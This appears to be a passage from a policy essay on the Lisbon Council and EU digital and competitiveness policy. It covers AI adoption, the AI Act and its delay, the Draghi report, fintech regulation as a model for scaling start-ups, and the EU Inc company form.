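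AI adoption varies widely within Europe. In 2025, 42% of companies in Denmark used AI, compared with 5.2% in Romania. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the European chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) finds that small and medium-sized firms lag behind large ones in every country she studied. She also finds that adoption goes together with higher labour productivity, especially where companies use AI for image recognition or to automate processes. This fits Hofheinz's 2016 prediction, although productive companies may simply be quicker to buy AI.

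Companies mostly blame a lack of skills. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis of Eurostat data by the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), reports that 71% of such companies named a lack of expertise in 2024. The October 2026 survey found that high costs and skill shortages were the main obstacles, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Companies could give Eurostat more than one reason, so legal worries may still matter to many of them. But a government that wanted to raise adoption quickly would probably do better to train people than to amend the AI Act.

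### Does the AI Act hold Europe back?

Critics' best argument against the Act is its cost to small developers. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the €170,000 cost of an average high-risk system. That is only about 4%, but developers also need quality-management staff and procedures, which cost a start-up with one product nearly as much as a company with fifty. The FII Institute, a Saudi foundation that holds investment conferences, notes that the EU itself reported a tangible burden on AI start-ups.

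Developers also had to prepare for rules that were still unclear. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and the bodies writing them missed their deadlines. This was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay. CERRE's *AI from Act to Action* (2025), an event notice from a Brussels research centre on regulation, adds that the late changes for generative AI made the Act longer and more complex.

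Companies must also obey other laws. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, places the Act among a "swathe" of recent EU laws on digital competition, online safety and cybersecurity. These laws can conflict. Freshfields' *Law and politics in Brussels discussing the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the example of bias. A developer may need a lot of personal data to make sure a system treats groups fairly, but the GDPR restricts collecting and reusing it. Lawmakers evidently accepted this complaint, because the omnibus widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

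The Act's defenders can point out that it is less sweeping than this suggests. A shop that uses AI to plan deliveries, for example, has almost no obligations under it. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) argues that deregulation would weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a setter of international norms. She wants the EU to spend more, build its own digital infrastructure and regulate AI that has both civilian and military uses. Her point about credibility is hard to test, but the omnibus does weaken oversight, because someone whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan has to wait until December 2027 for the Act's high-risk protections.

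The timing makes it hard to blame the Act for slow adoption. The 8% figure describes 2023, before the Act was law, and none of its duties applied when the roundtable met in December 2024. A critic could answer that companies held back because they saw the rules coming, much as Hofheinz and Mandel argued in 2014 that a regulator's tone drives investment away. That would fit the period from 2021 to 2023, when lawmakers were negotiating and adoption barely moved from 7.7%. But adoption then rose by 12 percentage points in two years, as the Act became law and its first duties took effect. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably explains this pattern better than legislation does. The Act also can't explain why Danish companies are eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian ones, since both are subject to it.

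Adoption might still have risen faster without the Act. Nobody can rule this out, because there is no EU without the Act to compare against. Adoption is also a poor measure of the harm critics have in mind, because the heaviest duties fall on companies that develop AI rather than those that buy it. Figures on start-ups that moved abroad or products that never launched would be more useful.

Kennedy offers evidence of this second kind in *Speech of Mark Kennedy*, published by the Boston Global Forum, where he blames the EU's AI rules for large technology companies' delays in releasing new features. The delays were real, but other laws caused the two best-known ones, both in 2024. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and Meta postponed its AI assistant after the Irish data protection authority objected to its use of Europeans' posts for training.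 The GDPR, which led European firms to store and process less data, is more likely than the AI Act to have slowed AI before 2025.

### Science and copyright

In his last full year, Hofheinz's public work focused more on AI in science than on the AI Act. In November 2024 he chaired a panel at the AI for Science Forum in London, held by the Royal Society and Google DeepMind, on what infrastructure and rules would help AI deliver scientific breakthroughs. The speakers were soil scientist Asmeret Asefaw Berhe, computational biologist Fabian Theis, and Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy.

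The Lisbon Council also started Science Salon, a series of meetings that brought researchers together with officials and software engineers. A DeepMind director spoke at one. The series continued after Hofheinz's death. The Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 22 No.2* (2026) compares the promise of AI to the scientific revolution of Copernicus and Newton. Science suited the think tank because the EU and Google, which both funded it, wanted much the same thing in this field.

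Copyright is more divisive. In June 2025, two months after Hofheinz died, the Lisbon Council published *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* by João Pedro Quintais, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam. The paper covers how the AI Act and copyright law interact, including what EU law can require of a developer that trains its model in another country. The think tank had already announced a brief on AI and copyright in its newsletter for late 2024, so the project began under Hofheinz, though the arguments are Quintais's own.

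### Safety and catastrophic risk

Hofheinz rejected the fear that AI could destroy or overpower humanity. He opened the 2016 paper with warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and from Elon Musk, then answered that machines "can't think; they can only calculate". In 2018 he described such fears as marks of an insecure civilisation, and wrote that people had built the machines and were still in charge of them.

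He took misuse more seriously. He expected "bad guys" to use AI too, worried about convincing fake videos and attacks on democracy, and compared AI to the atomic bomb as something people had invented before they knew how to use it.

His case against the larger fear has aged badly. He argued in 2018 that a computer would struggle to explain gravity and could not understand the ideas in his brief, but current AI models can explain both. He also argued that people choose the goals, but this does not answer safety researchers' main worry that a capable system may pursue the goal it was given in a way nobody intended.

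A few months later, Luukas Ilves came closer to this worry in *Responsible, Safe and Secure AI* (Ilves, 2018), a Lisbon Council briefing for a summit in Tallinn. He warned that AI systems optimise a formula without common sense, so designers have to build in every safeguard explicitly. He reported that most AI researchers dismissed an AI catastrophe as science fiction, but that even sceptics could not rule it out. He called for public funding of safety research and for "kill switches", but opposed bans, even on autonomous weapons, under the heading "Don't throttle development". Ilves borrowed three principles from Hofheinz's brief and thanked him for his help, but there is no evidence that Hofheinz came to share his concern.

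By 2025 the Lisbon Council was using "AI safety" in a narrower sense. At the roundtable "AI Safety in Practice", speakers from Nvidia, Novo Nordisk and the Danish government's Brussels office discussed how to turn general principles into working methods. Mimmi Gersbro-Sundler of Novo Nordisk asked for consistency between health rules and AI rules, a concern about compliance and patients rather than losing control of AI. While Hofheinz was president, the think tank had announced an AI safety workshop with Lucilla Sioli, the head of the Commission's AI Office, as the main speaker, but its later report does not mention her. The report dates the roundtable only to the first half of 2025, so it may have taken place before or after Hofheinz's death in April.

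## Better rules and larger companies: reform after the Draghi report

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, treated the GDPR and the AI Act as one part of a much larger economic problem. His September 2024 report to the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, estimated that the EU needed €750–800 billion of extra investment a year, or 4.4–4.7% of its 2023 GDP. About €450 billion of that was for the energy transition, including transport, and the rest was for digital technology, defence and innovation. Most of the money would therefore address problems that have little to do with how the EU regulates software.

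Draghi traced Europe's weak productivity largely to its small technology industry. He calculated that, excluding technology, European and American productivity had grown at about the same pace since 2000. European companies did much of their research in mature industries such as cars, and no EU company started from scratch in the previous 50 years was worth more than €100 billion.

He blamed fragmented markets and scarce capital for much of this. Young companies that expand across Europe face different national rules in each country, so many look to the United States instead. European households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in America, but too little of Europe's savings reached growing companies. EU venture funds raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for American funds.

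Draghi also criticized regulation. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he warned that the GDPR and the AI Act overlapped. A year later he called for radical simplification of the GDPR and a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. But he did not estimate how much of the gap with America each cause explained, so people who want fewer rules and people who want more public investment can both cite him.

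### Scale Up Europe and "When Europe Scales"

In the summer of 2024, before Draghi published his report, the Lisbon Council announced Scale Up Europe, an initiative to help young companies expand across borders. In an unsigned statement, the Lisbon Council said it would focus on how governments could use their powers to help companies grow, rather than on "the rules and regulations that need to be repealed". It planned to study policies that had already worked. This emphasis differed considerably from that of 2014, when Hofheinz and Mandel warned that hostile rules and a hostile tone would drive investors away.

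A detailed programme followed on 8 April 2025 in *When Europe Scales*, a policy brief by David Osimo, Vittoria Barbieri and Cristina Moise. Its subtitle ends "Why Good Regulation Is More Important than Ever". Hofheinz took part in the launch but was not an author.

They rejected the usual story of European decline, according to Henning (2025) in *EU soll ihre Tech-Regeln vom Finanzsektor abschreiben*, an article for the German news service Tagesspiegel Background. The value of Europe's technology companies had risen sixfold in ten years, and the number of unicorns more than tenfold. The EU still had no cloud company as large as Amazon or Microsoft, but they thought other kinds of success counted too. The growth is real, but it began from a low base during a worldwide technology boom, so it does not show that Europe was catching up.

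The first group of proposals concerned the single market, which works much less well for services than for goods. Osimo, Barbieri and Moise wanted companies to have better information and a simpler, more centralised way to pay value-added tax. They argued that a company approved to offer a service in one member state should be able to offer it in the others with minimal extra work. They also wanted the EU to fund promising teams rather than individual projects.

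The Commission proposed something similar in 2004: service companies would mostly follow the law of their home country. Unions feared that companies would settle wherever labour and consumer rules were weakest, and Parliament removed the principle in 2006. Any new proposal would have to address the same fear.

On talent, the three wanted governments to align degrees and quality standards and make it easier to employ people in another member state. They called the EU's lack of power over education a permanent obstacle and suggested that the EU treaties might have to change. Since every member state must agree to a treaty change, this is the least likely of their proposals to happen soon.

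The most original idea was "digital-native regulation", in which new laws would come with programming interfaces that let computer systems exchange data. A company's accounting software could then send figures straight to an authority, without an employee retyping them. The three also wanted common digital infrastructure, including an identity wallet and shared data spaces, and public contracts that start-ups could realistically win.

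This would cut the cost of a rule without weakening it, so it answers the unions better than most simplification plans do. But it suits duties that consist of reporting facts, such as a company's energy use. The AI Act's high-risk duties are expensive because they require judgements that software can't make, such as whether a lending algorithm is fair.

### Learning from financial regulation

Osimo, Barbieri and Moise took their main evidence from fintech, the use of new technology in financial services. As Henning reports, they found it to be the only field in which Europe had produced more unicorns than China, and they named Klarna and Revolut as examples. They argued that this happened because of EU regulation, not because of its absence, and pointed to three measures:

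- The financial "passport" lets a company with a licence in one member state do business in the others with few additional requirements.
- The Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) gives companies common standards for bank transfers, including instant ones, on which they can build apps and digital wallets.
- The second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, obliges banks to give other companies access to account data and payment systems when customers agree.

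They wanted to extend this kind of access to loans, insurance and investments.

The mechanism is plausible because each measure removed a specific barrier. The passport meant that a payments start-up didn't need a licence in every country, and access to accounts meant that it didn't depend on the goodwill of the banks it hoped to compete with. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, adds that from 2009 fintech companies could run payment accounts across Europe without becoming regulated banks. Revolut, for example, began in London and later used a Lithuanian banking licence to serve customers across the EU.

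However, Revolut is a British company, and Britain's own regulators had worked hard to attract fintech, so its success isn't due to EU law alone. China's low count is probably due in part to Alipay and WeChat Pay, which left little room for newcomers. The rules also did less for the underlying payment networks. The Centre for European Reform describes how European banks gave up national card systems and sold their stakes in Visa and Mastercard, which still carry many European payments.

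Fintech companies are less satisfied than the brief suggests. The Brussels Times' *Fintech under regulatory pressure* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers between EU service markets cost as much as a tariff of over 100%. The fund infers that cost from how little Europeans trade across borders, so the estimate includes the effects of language and habit as well as law. Another complaint in the article is that a European digital identity, which could make checks on new customers much cheaper, is still not working.

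The comparison with finance is weakest for start-ups that need no licence. A passport works because an authority has examined a bank or payments company and continues to supervise it. Most software companies have no such licence to use abroad, and struggle instead with tax, employment and company law. Finance shows that one demanding rulebook can help newcomers, but its rules are not a ready-made model for the rest of the economy.

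### Stripe and the Scaling Europe Summit

The Lisbon Council launched the brief at the Scaling Europe Summit, which it held with Stripe. Hofheinz interviewed John Collison, Stripe's co-founder and president, on stage. According to the Lisbon Council's *How Startups and Scaleups Can Grow a Competitive Online Economy* (2025), Collison discussed the company's rise and the policies he wanted for Europe's online economy. The Lisbon Council later quoted him praising Europe's "incredible human capital". It also published a video, but its written accounts include none of Hofheinz's words, so it is unclear from them which of the brief's proposals he cared about most.

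Collison was an apt guest because he and his brother Patrick grew up in Ireland and built Stripe in California. Stripe also had an interest in the subject, because a payments company earns more when its customers grow and sell abroad, and benefits from rules that open up banks' systems. Tech.eu reported that Stripe's founders had publicly called for European reform that February.

Another session concerned EU Inc, a plan for a legal form of company valid across the EU. The speakers included Andreas Klinger, who co-led the campaign for it, and Hayley Halvarsson of Stripe Atlas, a service that helps founders set up American companies. Stripe could also sell help with setting up companies under the European form, though the plan would benefit its European rivals too.

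### Why start-ups leave

Of the 147 unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, 40 had moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States, according to Draghi's report. In 2015 Hofheinz had blamed such departures partly on capital but mostly on the lack of a single large market. Two competing explanations are that Europe regulates too much and that it has too little money for growing companies.

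Few Brussels economists call for outright deregulation. ECIPE, the think tank whose economists forecast in 2013 that the GDPR could cost 1.3% of GDP, comes fairly close. In 2024 it asked the EU to reconsider "overly stringent data protection standards". The fall in data use after the GDPR gives that request some support. But even ECIPE's *Competitive Harmonisation*, which finds the Draghi report too limited, emphasises common laws for corporate tax, employment, social security and companies. *The 28th Regime and Europe's competitiveness* (Ganev, 2025), a paper for a network of free-market institutes, likewise combines simpler rules with mutual recognition and the removal of barriers between countries.

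The departures are poor evidence for deregulation. The count stops three years before the AI Act became law. Moving to California also doesn't free a company from the GDPR or the AI Act, because both cover companies elsewhere that serve people in Europe. It does bring a company closer to American investors and customers and put it under a single, familiar body of company law. A start-up could escape the EU's digital rules by avoiding European customers altogether, but the count doesn't measure how many did.

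In a study of how the EU makes its laws, Bruegel finds no evidence that past programmes to cut red tape have had the desired effect. It adds that the current Commission has exempted some of its simplification plans from the usual checks on new legislation. The Centre for European Reform also complains that the EU passes badly designed laws, often to send a political signal, but its remedy is "smart regulation", which is close to the Lisbon Council's position.

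The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025), by contrast, warned EU leaders against a return to "failed models of deregulation" and argued that good jobs and collective bargaining were part of competitiveness. The warning has some force because rules that look like red tape to a founder may be an employee's only protection, but it does not explain why start-ups leave.

Scarce capital explains much more. In *Financing Innovative Ventures in Europe* (2026), Jörg Kukies, a former German finance minister, and Christian Noyer, a former governor of the Bank of France, trace the shortage of large young companies to a "lack of deep capital". The Milken Institute's *Investing in Europe's Competitiveness* (2025) reports that EU pension funds put 4.3% of their money into private equity, venture capital and infrastructure in 2022, while American funds tend to put in more than 10%. European funds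 are also much smaller. Draghi put pension assets at 32% of GDP in the EU and 142% in the United States. Together, the figures imply that American funds invest about ten times as much in these assets, relative to the size of the economy.

Yet capital is scarce partly because markets are divided. An investor will pay less for a company that must enter 27 countries one by one, and many American investors ask a start-up to incorporate in Delaware before they invest. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Scaling needs scale* therefore recommends common rules for companies and finance first, then deeper capital markets. In *To compete, Europe needs scale*, Thomadakis (2026) calls fragmentation a "much bigger obstacle" than complicated regulation.

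The Lisbon Council's diagnosis holds up fairly well under this test. A better single market would help companies find both customers and investors, and it does not require weaker protection. The obvious gap in *When Europe Scales* is funding. Its three headings are the market, talent and regulation, but a start-up that could sell easily in every member state would still need money to expand.

### The start-up strategy and EU Inc

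Seven weeks after the summit, on 28 May 2025, the Commission published its strategy for start-ups and scale-ups. It promised an EU-wide company form, easier access to talent and public contracts, and a fund for companies that need large investments. Much of this matched the brief, but founders, investors and Draghi had asked for similar things, so the overlap does not prove that the Lisbon Council influenced the strategy. Commission staff acknowledged that an initiative with the same aim had existed since 2016 and that conditions for growth were still inadequate. Europe already had over 35,000 early-stage start-ups, more than any other region.

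The Commission proposed the company form, EU Inc, on 18 March 2026. People also call it the "28th regime" because companies could choose it instead of the company law of any of the 27 member states. Osimo, Barbieri and Moise had considered it essential but warned that governments would be reluctant to give up power. They recalled that member states took 40 years to agree on an earlier form, the European Company.

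Their warning was sound. On 23 October 2026 the member states adopted a negotiating position that keeps online registration within two days for at most €100. EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026) reports that the member states removed the central digital register and the chapter on insolvency. They kept a scheme for paying employees in stock options, but limited its tax rules to companies with fewer than 750 employees and at most €150 million in annual turnover.

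The founders' campaign fears that without a central register EU Inc will remain divided among national systems. Tech.eu's *EU Inc* (2026) reports that even before the ministers' vote, the proposal's creators warned that negotiations had gutted it. A company could still register quickly, but if each country keeps its own register and insolvency law, investors may have to study national law, and much of the purpose of EU Inc was to spare them that work.

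Unions object for a different reason. The member states' position would generally let the country where a company has its registered office decide whether employees take part in running the company. ETUC's general secretary, Esther Lynch, called this "a loophole factory for multinationals". The workers' group of the EESC, an EU advisory body, also fears letterbox companies, which are registered in one country and do their real business in another, according to the EESC's *28th Regime*. Restricting who can use the company form could reduce the risk. Bruegel (2025) has proposed a version for new, independent ventures with the potential to grow fast, which would keep multinationals out.

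At the end of October the proposal was still before a parliamentary committee, with a plenary session provisionally set for 12 November. Parliament has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the member states, and Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) described adoption of the law by the end of the year as difficult.

### The Lisbon Council after Hofheinz

Hofheinz's successors continued the work on competitiveness. In September 2025 they held a lunch on the first anniversary of the Draghi report, where Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, spoke first. Ann Mettler, co-founder of the Lisbon Council, argued there that Europe could do well by using AI even without companies that rival the global leaders. The think tank's *Next Gear* (2025) is favourable to the Commission's coming digital omnibus and claims that "Europe has listened and acted", but later that year the Lisbon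 Council wrote that progress was "far from where it should be".

That strategy would leave Europe dependent on foreign suppliers, which raises the question of digital sovereignty, or control over the technology a society relies on. Mike Bracken, a senior fellow, wrote in a 2025 essay for the Lisbon Council that sovereignty comes from having "agency over policy decisions", not from owning every layer of the technology. He has a point, since a government that can't run a good digital service won't gain much from owning the servers. But a foreign government can order its companies to cut off a customer, and control over policy won't restore the service. Bracken's definition also suits the American cloud companies that support the think tank.

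The second Scaling Europe Summit took place in May 2026. The Lisbon Council's *Scaling Europe Summit 2026* (2026) describes a discussion among founders and a speech by Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible for simplification, who said that much remained to be done. In its *Newsletter Vol. 23 No.1* (2026), the think tank again asked for active government, writing that the answer "cannot simply be to let it be". It also claimed that start-ups and scale-ups generate 15% of EU GDP. That figure is so high that it probably compares the companies' market value, rather than what they produce, with GDP.

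In its 2026 newsletter, the Lisbon Council also took a harder view of data protection than Ilves and Osimo had in 2019. Policymakers had promised in 2016 that strong data rules would make privacy a competitive strength, but for years, it wrote, "that promise never materialised". It saw new hope in advertising that uses retailers' own customer data and in techniques that let companies analyse data while revealing less about individuals. The chief economist of IAB Europe, which represents the online advertising industry, spoke at its roundtable on the subject.
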